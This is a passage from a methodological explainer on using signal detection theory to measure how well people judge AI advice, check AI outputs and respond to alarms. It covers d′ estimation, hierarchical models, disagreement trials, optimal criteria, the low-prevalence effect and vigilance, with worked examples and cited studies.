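where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). The variance of d′ is the sum of this quantity for H and for F. Carla's correct advice contributes 0.07 and her wrong advice contributes 0.17, for a standard error of 0.49. The quarter of the trials on which the AI was wrong therefore produces over 70% of the variance. Sixty more correct recommendations would lower the standard error only to 0.44, whereas twenty more wrong ones would lower it to 0.35. Even these figures are optimistic. With 16 trials of each kind and a true d′ of 1.5, the approximation gives a variance of 0.24, and Miller's exact calculation gives 0.29.

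Miller suggests 50 to 100 trials of each kind when d′ is below 3. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, each participant would need to see 500 to 1,000 recommendations to get that many wrong ones.

Conditions with different numbers of trials are also hard to compare. Another of Miller's simulations split 40 people with an identical true d′ of 2.56 between a short condition (20 signals and 20 non-signals) and a long one (80 of each). A statistical test found a significantly higher d′ in the short condition 8.8% of the time, rather than the expected 2.5%. An experiment that compares a more accurate AI with a less accurate one could have the same problem, because the two give different numbers of wrong recommendations.

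### Pooling people, and what hierarchical models do instead

With so few trials per person, one option is to add up everyone's counts and calculate a single d′, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, advise doing this only for people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria. If two people both have a d′ of 2, but one has c = −1 and the other has c = +1, their pooled hit rate is 74% and their pooled false alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.28.

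Pooling can also produce a positive d′ when no individual has any sensitivity. Suppose one person sees 90 correct and 10 wrong recommendations and accepts 80% of them at random, while another sees 50 of each and accepts 20% at random. Both have a d′ of 0, but their combined counts give H = 59%, F = 30% and a d′ of 0.74, because the person who accepted more advice also saw better advice. Any d′ that a reader calculates from a study's group averages is open to this kind of distortion.

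A hierarchical (or multilevel) model keeps people separate while letting each person's estimate draw on the others. The two equations for z(H) and z(F) can be written as one:

z(probability of accepting) = −c + d′x

where x is +½ for correct advice and −½ for wrong advice. This is an ordinary regression equation. The model gives every person their own c and d′, and assumes that these values vary around a group average in a bell-shaped way. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such models over calculating the measures one person at a time, and supplies software for both. A Bayesian version also starts from a stated range of plausible values and returns a range for each person and for the group. Peters and Scharlau used a hierarchical model for their image-sorting experiment.

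Suppose the average d′ in Carla's group is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. The model would move her estimate from 1.37 to about 1.03 and reduce its standard error from 0.49 to 0.31. The estimate for someone with 500 trials would hardly change. A participant who rejects all ten errors no longer gets an infinite d′, because the group's data make very high values implausible. This adjustment assumes that Carla resembles the other participants, so if she is an expert among novices, the model will underestimate her d′.

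### The person who ignores the AI

More data and better models make estimates of d′ more precise, but they do not establish what it measures. Dan is 70% accurate at an evenly balanced two-choice task, favours neither answer, and never looks at the AI's advice. If his errors are unrelated to the AI's, his answer matches the AI's in 70% of the cases where the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, his answer matches only if he is wrong too, in 30% of cases. An experimenter who counts every match as acceptance gets H = 0.70, F = 0.30, c = 0 and a d′ of 1.05. Someone who also ignored the advice but was 90% accurate would get a d′ of 2.56.

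The size of this apparent sensitivity depends on how much Dan's errors overlap with the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and Dan is right in 75% of the cases it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, he is still 70% accurate, but his apparent d′ falls to 0.67. Changing the task or the AI system can therefore change d′ even if people treat advice the same way.

The remedy is to count only the trials on which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Dan, Eva and Finn are equally skilled, and their errors are again unrelated to the AI's. Each judges 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. All three initially disagree with the AI in 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those. Eva switches to the AI's answer in half of her disagreements, whether or not it is right. Finn switches just as often as Eva when the AI is right but much less often when it is wrong.

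| | Accepts, all trials (correct; wrong) | d′, all trials | Switches after disagreeing (correct; wrong) | d′, disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 56 of 80; 6 of 20 | 1.05 | 0 of 24; 0 of 14 | undefined | 70% |
| Eva | 68 of 80; 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 12 of 24; 7 of 14 | 0 | 75% |
| Finn | 68 of 80; 9 of 20 | 1.16 | 12 of 24; 3 of 14 | 0.79 | 79% |

Across all trials, Dan looks almost as discerning as Finn and much more discerning than Eva, although Eva, unlike Dan, gained something from the advice. Only the trials where they disagreed with the advice distinguish Finn, who can judge it, from the other two. Dan never switches, so his d′ needs a correction, and the log-linear rule gives −0.22. This value is negative only because adding 0.5 raises a rate based on 14 trials more than a rate based on 24.

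Research on AI advice has moved towards disagreement trials. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten scored all trials and ten used two measures introduced in 2023 that cover only disagreements. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers a person corrects after seeing correct advice, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of correct first answers they keep after seeing wrong advice. In a two-choice task these are H and 1 − F for the disagreements, so readers can calculate d′ from the published values by adding their z-scores.

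*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also leave out trials on which the first answer already matched the advice, because agreement on those trials doesn't clearly show reliance. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) points out that scores based on all trials count a person as over-relying when their first answer was wrong and happened to match the AI's wrong answer. It prefers accuracy after initial disagreement, which depends less on how accurate the person was before seeing the advice. But like any accuracy score, this measure combines H and F.

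### What disagreement trials cost

To find the disagreements, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats this as an advantage because it stops people from relying on the AI without forming their own view. But for that reason, the results may not apply to a radiologist who sees the software's flag together with the scan.

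A control group without AI can stand in for the first answers, as it did for some of the data that Berger and colleagues analysed. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, then

H (all trials) = m + (1 − m) × H (disagreements)

where m is the share of control-group answers that match the AI when it is right. For people like Finn, 0.85 = 0.70 + 0.30 × H, so H is 0.5, as in the table. The same equation works for F if m is the share that matches the AI when it is wrong. This gives an estimate for a group but says nothing about any one person's disagreements.

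The remaining trials are also few. In Berger and colleagues' data, people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and disagreements in which the AI was wrong made up only 13% of all cases. At that rate, a participant who sees 40 cases would supply about five usable trials for estimating F.

These trials are also a selected set, which differs from person to person. The AI is right 63% of the time when Dan disagrees with it, but only 31% of the time when someone who is 90% accurate does. The more skilled person has good reason to switch less often, so a difference in c between them need not reflect a difference in attitude. The selection also affects d′, because its formula assumes two whole bell curves. If the AI was right and the person disagreed, the person's own evidence must have been misleading, so the evidence on these trials covers only part of the original curve.

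Finally, disagreement trials leave out the errors that the person and the AI share, which are 6 of the AI's 20 errors in the example. A hospital that wants to know how many of its software's errors go uncorrected needs the rates for all trials, because those include the shared errors. A researcher who wants to know whether people can evaluate advice needs the rates for disagreement trials. Researchers can report both if they collected people's first answers.

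### When one curve is wider than the other

The formula for d′ assumes that the signal and non-signal curves have the same spread. If they don't, a change of criterion alone will change d′.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested this with 31 professional airport screeners. Each inspected 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. Half the prohibited items were familiar from training and half were new. For two blocks of images, the screeners decided as they would at work. For the other two, the researchers told them to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed how often they rejected bags, so the analysis covers the other 21.

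| | H | F | d′ | A′ | d_a (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items, normal instruction | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.916 | 2.03 |
| Familiar items, liberal instruction | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.899 | 2.08 |
| New items, normal instruction | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 0.851 | 1.28 |
| New items, liberal instruction | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.817 | 1.19 |

The screeners' d′ fell significantly under the liberal instruction, which told them to be more suspicious, for both familiar and new items. A′, another sensitivity index, also fell significantly. A real loss of ability is unlikely, because eye tracking showed that the screeners looked at the prohibited items about as often under both instructions. They also spent longer on each bag under the liberal instruction, which should have helped them if anything.

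The last column allows for unequal spreads. It uses

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the standard deviation of the non-signal curve divided by that of the signal curve. With s = 1, this is simply d′. Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6 on the basis of earlier baggage experiments, which means that the evidence from bags with a prohibited item varies about 1.7 times as much as the evidence from harmless bags. One likely reason is that some prohibited items are much easier to recognise than others. With this setting, neither small change in d_a was statistically significant. A null result from 21 people is weak evidence on its own, but the two d_a values moved in opposite directions, whereas d′ fell both times.

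The same problem may exist for advice, possibly in reverse. If some of an AI's errors are obvious and others are almost impossible to notice, while its correct answers all look about equally sound, the non-signal curve will be wider and s will exceed 1. d′ will then rise as people become more liberal, so an interface that only encouraged people to accept more advice would seem to have improved their ability to recognise good advice.

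### Why A′ is no way out

A′ appeals to researchers because it needs no z-scores, so a rate of 0 or 1 causes fewer problems, and because it has a reputation for assuming nothing about bell curves. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Straight lines drawn through that point from the corners of the plot mark out the largest and smallest areas that a curve of the usual shape could enclose, and A′ is the average of the two. When H is at least as large as F,

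A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The companion measure of bias is

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

which runs from −1 (always "yes") to +1 (always "no"). Ana, who accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong advice, has an A′ of 0.85 and a B″ of −0.45.

*Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) examined 40 of the 403 articles that had cited the papers behind the indices A′ and B″. Of the 28 that applied the indices to data, 25 justified them as nonparametric or free of assumptions about distributions. The paper shows that both indices do make such assumptions. Any index that turns one pair of hit and false-alarm rates into a score gives certain other pairs the same score, and those pairs form an ROC curve whose shape implies an assumption about the distributions. B″ is a rescaled likelihood ratio for two logistic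 distributions, which look much like normal ones. A′ behaves as if the distributions were logistic when sensitivity is low and rectangular when it is high.

For an observer with a d′ of 1.5 whose evidence follows two normal curves of equal variance, A′ therefore falls from 0.85 at c = 0 to 0.82 at c = −1. A′ also treats liberal and conservative observers symmetrically, as d′ does, so it failed in the same way at the airport.

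Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use A′ to rate the explanations that accompany film recommendations. Such an explanation typically makes two claims, that the film has some feature and that the viewer likes that feature. Son and Bolton score each claim as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection, then combine the two. In the strict version, one false claim makes the whole explanation an error. They tested four sets of 30 film and feature pairs:

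| How the features were chosen | A′, strict version | A′, lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| True of the film, viewer's taste ignored | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Suited to the viewer, film ignored | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| By an existing explanation method | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For an unbiased judge, the strict scores correspond to about 52%, 80%, 80% and 94% correct. Son and Bolton recommend the strict version because the lenient one barely distinguishes half-true explanations from good ones. They call A′ nonparametric, but the strict ranking has such large gaps that the choice of index probably matters little here. More concerning, explanations that ignored the viewer's taste still scored 0.79 on the claim about taste, far above chance. The small sample may have inflated the scores, or the definition of a "liked" feature may have, since it included any feature of a film the viewer had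 given at least three stars out of five.

### Confidence ratings

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates doesn't determine the shape of the ROC curve, but confidence ratings can supply several pairs from the same trials. For example, a participant could rate 100 correct and 100 wrong recommendations on a four-point confidence scale.

| | Surely right | Probably right | Probably wrong | Surely wrong |
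|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 34 | 35 | 23 | 8 |
| Wrong advice | 16 | 19 | 23 | 42 |

If we count only "surely right" as acceptance, H is 0.34 and F is 0.16. Adding "probably right" raises them to 0.69 and 0.35, and adding "probably wrong" raises them to 0.92 and 0.58. The four categories therefore give three points on the curve, with d′ values of 0.58, 0.88 and 1.20. This invented participant's apparent sensitivity roughly doubles as the criterion becomes more liberal. When we plot z(H) against z(F), the points lie close to a straight line. Its slope, s, is about 1.5, which shows that the evidence is more spread out for wrong advice than for correct advice. The area under the curve is about 0.71 if we join the points with straight lines and 0.73 if we fit a smooth curve. This area is the chance that the participant would rate a random piece of correct advice above a random piece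 of wrong advice, and it doesn't depend on where they draw the line for accepting.

Sterchi and colleagues used this method in a second experiment with 124 screeners, who gave a decision and a five-point confidence rating for each bag. The points fell roughly on straight lines with an average slope of 0.54, which agrees with the first experiment, although no one had told these screeners to change their criterion. The slope should be checked before it is applied to other tasks. A slope far from 1 implies that performance falls below chance at some criterion. This hardly matters for skilled screeners but would matter for people whose sensitivity is low, as it often is with AI advice.

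Confidence ratings have drawbacks too. They spread the same few wrong recommendations over more categories, which can produce rates of 0 and 1, although Hautus notes that researchers can merge neighbouring categories to avoid this. They are also useful only if a person's confidence predicts what they would do under a different criterion.

When a study has no ratings, Sterchi and colleagues advise looking at H and F first. If H rises while F falls, people have improved, and no index is needed to show it. The choice of index matters when both rates move in the same direction. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fullest display made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice. Calculated with equal spreads, sensitivity rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38. With s = 0.5 it rose from 0.49 to 0.71, and with s = 1.5 it fell from 0.18 to 0.15.

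## Where should the criterion for accepting advice sit, and what happens when errors are rare?

With a c of −0.16, Carla might trust one AI too much and another too little. We can also use signal detection theory to calculate the best criterion for a person, given how often the adviser is right, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how well the person can tell right advice from wrong.

### Deriving the best criterion

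The stake on correct advice is the gain from accepting it plus the loss from rejecting it, because that sum is the full difference the reviewer's choice makes when the advice is correct. Likewise, the stake on wrong advice is the gain from rejecting it plus the loss from accepting it.

Let q be the chance that the advice is correct, once the reviewer has looked at the case. Compared with rejecting, accepting gains the first stake with probability q and loses the second with probability 1 − q. Accepting is better on average when

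q/(1 − q) > (stake on wrong advice)/(stake on correct advice)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before the reviewer looked, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. As before, p is the share of the advice that is correct. Dividing both sides by p/(1 − p) gives the likelihood ratio at which the reviewer should switch from rejecting to accepting:

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of rejecting wrong advice + cost of accepting it)/(value of accepting correct advice + cost of rejecting it)]

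Since ln β = c × d′, the same point on the evidence scale is

c* = ln β*/d′

The rule also applies outside advice. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, states it for operators who watch for signals, and Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, apply it to choices between two sounds. The same rule gives the 36% cut-off in the flight example from Hullman and colleagues, where the stakes were $1.00 on a punctual flight and $1.80 on a late one.

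When the two stakes are equal, β* depends only on p. If an AI is right half the time, β* is 1 and the best criterion is neutral. If it is right 80% of the time, β* is 0.25, so the reviewer should accept its advice unless the evidence in the case is more than four times as probable with wrong advice as with correct advice. The criterion is lower because a good track record is itself a reason to believe the advice.

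Ana, who had a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.51 with such an AI, was slightly too strict. Her best criterion was −0.90, which would have raised her accuracy from 84% to 85%, although she would have accepted 55% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. When the developer raised the AI's accuracy to 95%, Ana kept the same criterion, which was now much too strict, and her accuracy was 88.5%. Her new best criterion was −1.92, which would have made her accuracy 95.3%, slightly higher than the AI's, but she would have accepted 88% of its errors.

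Everyone who faces the same adviser and the same stakes has the same β*, but c* also depends on d′. With the 80% AI and equal stakes, a person with a d′ of 3 often sees evidence strong enough to justify a rejection, and should accept only 15% of the AI's errors. A person with a d′ of 0.5 can barely judge the advice and hardly ever sees such evidence, so they do best to accept almost all of the advice, including 99% of the errors.

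p should be the chance that this particular kind of advice is right. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* therefore works out a separate best criterion for each possible output of an aid. The radiologist in the running example shifted the task criterion by 0.77 in each direction, but the best shift was 0.90. The two shifts should be equal only because half the invented patients have tumours. When tumours are rare, a flag is much less likely to be right than an all-clear.

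### An AI that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1 checks 1,000 outputs from an AI, of which 980 are correct and 20 are wrong. If the stakes are equal, β* is about 1/49 and c* is −3.89. The reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least 49 times as probable with a wrong output as with a correct one. Such evidence is so rare that the reviewer would catch only about one error per 140,000 outputs checked, so the best policy in practice is to accept everything.

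To catch half the errors, the reviewer would need to move the criterion to −0.5. The hit rate would then be 84%, so the reviewer would reject about 155 correct outputs along with the 10 wrong ones. The share of outputs handled correctly would fall from 98% to about 83%.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a needless rejection. Catching 10 errors and needlessly rejecting 155 correct outputs beats accepting everything once an accepted error is about 16 times as bad. At that ratio, though, the reviewer could do better by catching about 5 errors and rejecting about 52 correct outputs. Catching 10, half of the errors, becomes the best policy only at a ratio of about 30 to 1. A ratio like that is realistic in some jobs, such as those where a rejection means a two-minute recheck and an accepted error takes an hour to repair.

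The table shows the best policy at several cost ratios, for this reviewer and for one with a d′ of 2.

| Cost of an accepted error relative to a needless rejection | d′ = 1: errors caught (of 20) | d′ = 1: correct outputs rejected (of 980) | d′ = 2: errors caught (of 20) | d′ = 2: correct outputs rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| 50 | 14 | 309 | 17 | 158 |
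| 100 | 18 | 573 | 18 | 255 |

If accepting an error is only as bad as needlessly rejecting correct advice, a reviewer who catches none of the 20 errors is following the best available policy. If it is 100 times as bad, the same behaviour is a serious failure. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but makes 155 needless rejections is rejecting far too much at a ratio of 5 to 1, because the 10 errors caught are worth only 50 needless rejections. Judging whether people relied on the AI too much requires knowing the AI's error rate and how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as the share of wrong advice they accepted.

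*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the perceived costs of errors and of interventions among the factors that shape how an overseer interprets signs of trouble. If an organisation doesn't state those costs, each reviewer has to guess them. A legal duty to have a person check the outputs doesn't raise that person's d′, and at a d′ of 1 no criterion catches most of the errors without also flagging many correct outputs.

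### People move the criterion too little

In experiments where the best criterion is known, people usually move towards it but stop short. Researchers call this "conservatism", meaning that people stay too close to neutral. This differs from a conservative c, which is a positive value of c.

Wismer and Bohil (2017), in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, asked 84 students to diagnose one of two invented diseases from the height of a bar. The heights overlapped enough to give a d′ of 1. One disease was three times as common as the other, so the best β was 3. Students who practised by giving answers and getting feedback averaged a β of 1.34. Students who practised by watching examples with the correct label averaged 1.15, close to the value of 1 expected if they had ignored the difference in frequency.

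By the last block, the first group had reached a β of 1.70 and was right 70% of the time. The best possible score was 78%, and always naming the common disease would have given 75%. People who use a reliable AI can similarly fall below the AI's accuracy by giving too much weight to their own weak evidence. The criterion explains only part of the students' shortfall, because an observer with a d′ of 1 who held β steady at 1.70 would have scored about 76%. The students probably also applied their criterion inconsistently.

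Frequencies and payoffs enter the formula in the same way, but people respond to them differently. In an experiment reported in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people saw two squares for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more dots. Some cues indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and others indicated that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Under the formula, β should be 3 for both kinds of cue.

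| Cue shown before the squares, favouring the left side | Median c | Median best c |
|---|---|---|
| Left is three times as likely | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Left earns three times as much | 0.19 | 0.69 |

People shifted their criterion about three-quarters of the way to the optimum for frequency, but little more than a quarter of the way for reward. The first figure depends slightly on the benchmark, because the side announced as "three times as likely" to be correct was correct on only 66% of trials. The announced odds are the fairer benchmark, because participants got no feedback that could have revealed this discrepancy.

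If the same holds for advice, people will adjust their criterion more when they learn that an AI is often wrong than when they learn that its errors are serious. That would be a problem for people overseeing very accurate systems, where the main reason to be strict is the harm from an error.

People also find it hard to set weak evidence aside. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or no memory to go on and a strong reason to avoid one type of error. They could have avoided it by nearly always giving the safe answer, but they still made it at least 25% of the time in the first experiment, despite feedback on every trial. Most kept relying partly on information they knew was useless. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, the gap between participants' actual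 criterion and the best one grew as the image became fainter, for both autistic and non-autistic participants.

These results suggest that people will fall furthest short of optimal performance when the adviser is good and their own judgment is poor, because the best criterion is then furthest from neutral. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found this pattern with a diagnostic aid. Performance was below optimal throughout, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

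With the 98% AI and equal stakes, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 who moves only a third of the way to the best criterion will catch about 4 of the 20 errors and reject about 35 correct outputs. Someone who looked only at the errors would see 16 misses and conclude that the reviewer trusted the AI too much, when the reviewer was actually rejecting too often.

### Rare targets and missed errors

Research on visual search describes a related pattern in which the signal is a rare target, such as a weapon or a tumour. The target corresponds to an AI's error, so a stricter criterion for reporting a target means accepting more of the AI's outputs.

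People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Professionals show the effect too. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* compared how breast-screening clinicians read the same cancers during what they took to be their normal work, where 1% of cases had cancer, and in an experiment, where half did. Clinicians missed cancers during normal work that they found in the experiment. The settings differed in other ways, but clinicians had more reason to be careful during normal work, when they believed the patients were real.

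*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The largest criterion shifts came from small studies, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. The true shift may therefore be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion that rarity mainly affects the criterion.

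According to the best-criterion rule, people should demand more evidence before reporting a rare event. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when targets were common. If their false alarm rate was also 7%, their d′ was 2.95. With that d′, the criterion that maximises accuracy when only 1% of displays have a target would miss about 53% of targets. People missed 30%. The false alarm rate is assumed, but the calculation shows that misses can rise sharply even when people shift their criterion too little to maximise accuracy. The misses are alarming because missing a weapon or a cancer does far more harm than a needless search, and the accuracy calculation leaves out that difference.

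Adding people does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, individuals missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A second reviewer with the same strict criterion would add little scrutiny of an AI's rare errors.

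Feedback also affects the criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of real AI outputs often learn about errors late or never, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how reluctant these reviewers become to flag errors.

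Most successful remedies change what people expect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Detection rose only when they placed short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback among the normal trials. False alarms rose too, as they would with a looser criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested another way of making targets more common, inserting extra known cases, and found it no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan.

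Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with workers on a medical labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, but the practice images with feedback were either 20% or 50% cancerous. Practising on the 50% set reduced misses. The researchers also asked some workers for a probability instead of a yes or no, then corrected the pooled probabilities using images with known answers, which reduced errors further. In AI oversight, collecting probabilities lets the organisation set the criterion afterwards, based on how serious it considers misses and false alarms, instead of leaving that choice to the reviewers.

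Misses can sometimes be reduced without adding false alarms. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's prompts missed fewer cancers than people who saw the prompts from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

### Long watches

Checking outputs all day is difficult both because errors are rare and because detection can decline over time. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double steps and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether the watcher loses sensitivity or adopts a stricter criterion.

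Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to two papers from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady, and J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. In a 1977 review, John Swets concluded that the criterion almost always tightened and that d′ usually did not change. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then narrowed the exceptions to tasks in which events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, however, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 conditions they analysed from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.71.

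Part of that apparent loss may come from the way researchers measure it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but false alarms can't fall much when they are already rare. Suppose a watcher sees 20 signals and 200 non-signals in each half of a shift, detects 16 signals in the first half and 12 in the second, and never raises a false alarm. With the log-linear correction, d′ falls from 3.60 to 3.05. A watcher whose true d′ stayed at 4 while the criterion tightened would typically produce a record like this.

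Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included creatures without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every non-target. When they compared the targets with only these similar words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored large parts of the earlier literature. Also, one experiment with short vigils can't overturn findings from very different tasks.

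A watcher's attention may also lapse. Someone with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% who looks away for a quarter of the time will drop to 60% and 7.5%. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.12 to 1.69 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59, although neither has changed while the person is watching. Klein and Feltmate report that a reanalysis of a large data set, using a model that allowed for lapses, found evidence of lapses in place of the earlier evidence of lost sensitivity. They still reject the view that sensitivity never declines. The tightening of the criterion is better established, and the size of any real loss of sensitivity remains unsettled.

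The criterion may tighten because watchers learn how rare the signals are. Gawron describes operators who train on frequent signals, expect the same rate at work and then gradually adjust. Some of the decline would then occur because operators are moving towards the best criterion for the real frequency, at least if the two kinds of error are about equally serious. She also describes a "vicious circle" in which operators estimate the frequency of signals from their own reports. A strict operator reports few signals, concludes that signals are rare and becomes stricter still. A person reviewing AI output who never learns about missed errors could fall into the same pattern.

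These explanations call for different remedies. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call restored performance and feedback on results helped, but urging people to pay attention did not. Breaks address lapses and fatigue, while accurate information about errors and their consequences helps people set the criterion. The clocks, tones and flashes in the classic experiments are much simpler than the outputs of an AI system, so performance may decline at a different rate when people review AI outputs. A manager who sees a reviewer catching fewer errors late in a shift should also check how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects. If that number has fallen too, a likely explanation is that the reviewer now requires stronger evidence to reject an output or is paying less attention. If it has stayed the same or risen, the reviewer has probably become worse at telling good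 outputs from bad.

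## What has the framework shown about alarms and warnings?

Alarms such as smoke detectors, cockpit collision warnings and hospital monitors can spare people a long watch by alerting them to possible problems. A detector's sensitivity depends on its sensors and algorithms, but its designer chooses the threshold for sounding the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that designers typically set this threshold low because they assume that a missed event is worse than a false alarm.

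### Why most alarms for rare events are false

A detector that catches 95% of events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases without one has a d′ of 3.29 and a neutral criterion. That d′ is far better than the radiologist's 1.52. If 1 case in 1,000 contains an event, then in 100,000 cases the detector will catch 95 of the 100 events and give 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms will be right, a positive predictive value of about 2%. If half the cases contained an event, 95% of its alarms would be right.

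The designer can raise the threshold, but at a price. The table keeps d′ at 3.29 and moves only the criterion.

| Detector's criterion (c) | Events caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98 | about 12,600 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 74 | about 410 | 15% |
| 1.645 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

This detector has to miss half of the events for half of its alarms to be right. It would need a d′ of about 4.75 to reach 50% while catching 95 events. Wickens and Colcombe mention air traffic systems in which well over half of the conflict alerts may be false. When events are rare, a detector doesn't have to be bad to produce that many false alerts.

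An alarm that is right 2% of the time still carries information, because the event is 19 times as likely after it sounds as before. Under the best-criterion rule, a person who can't check and must either act or do nothing should act on every alarm when a missed event is more than about 53 times as bad as a needless response. Missing a fire in an occupied building may well be that bad, but this is less likely for a minor fault that someone will notice an hour later anyway.

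### Crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly to the next one, or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk produced it in an experiment with 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, 2014). An automatic monitor checked 100 containers, of which about 30 were faulty, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container that set off an alert. They could not inspect the containers, and they had to do arithmetic at the same time. One group had a yes-or-no alarm, which went off for 68 containers, 43% of which were faulty. These students repaired only 38 of the 68.

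The experiment's scoring suggests that the students followed the alarm too often, although their behavior looks like too little trust. They lost two points for each needless repair and each missed fault. Repairing after every alarm would have produced about 40 errors, ignoring every alarm about 30, and following 38 alarms at random about 35. The students would therefore have lost fewer points by ignoring the alarm, even before counting the time that repairs took from the other task.

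Many people respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms to be correct, a habit called probability matching. When nobody can check an alarm, either responding to every alarm or responding to none works at least as well as matching. Outside the laboratory, a missed event may be far worse than a needless response, and in that case ignoring any alarm is dangerous. Urging people to take alarms seriously does not change the threshold that made most of them false.

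### Alarm compliance and alarm reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did an experimental task that resembled controlling a production plant. They partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the data the students were judging. Joachim Meyer's results suggested that trust in a warning has two dimensions. Alarm compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and alarm reliance means refraining from action, or from precautions, while it is silent.

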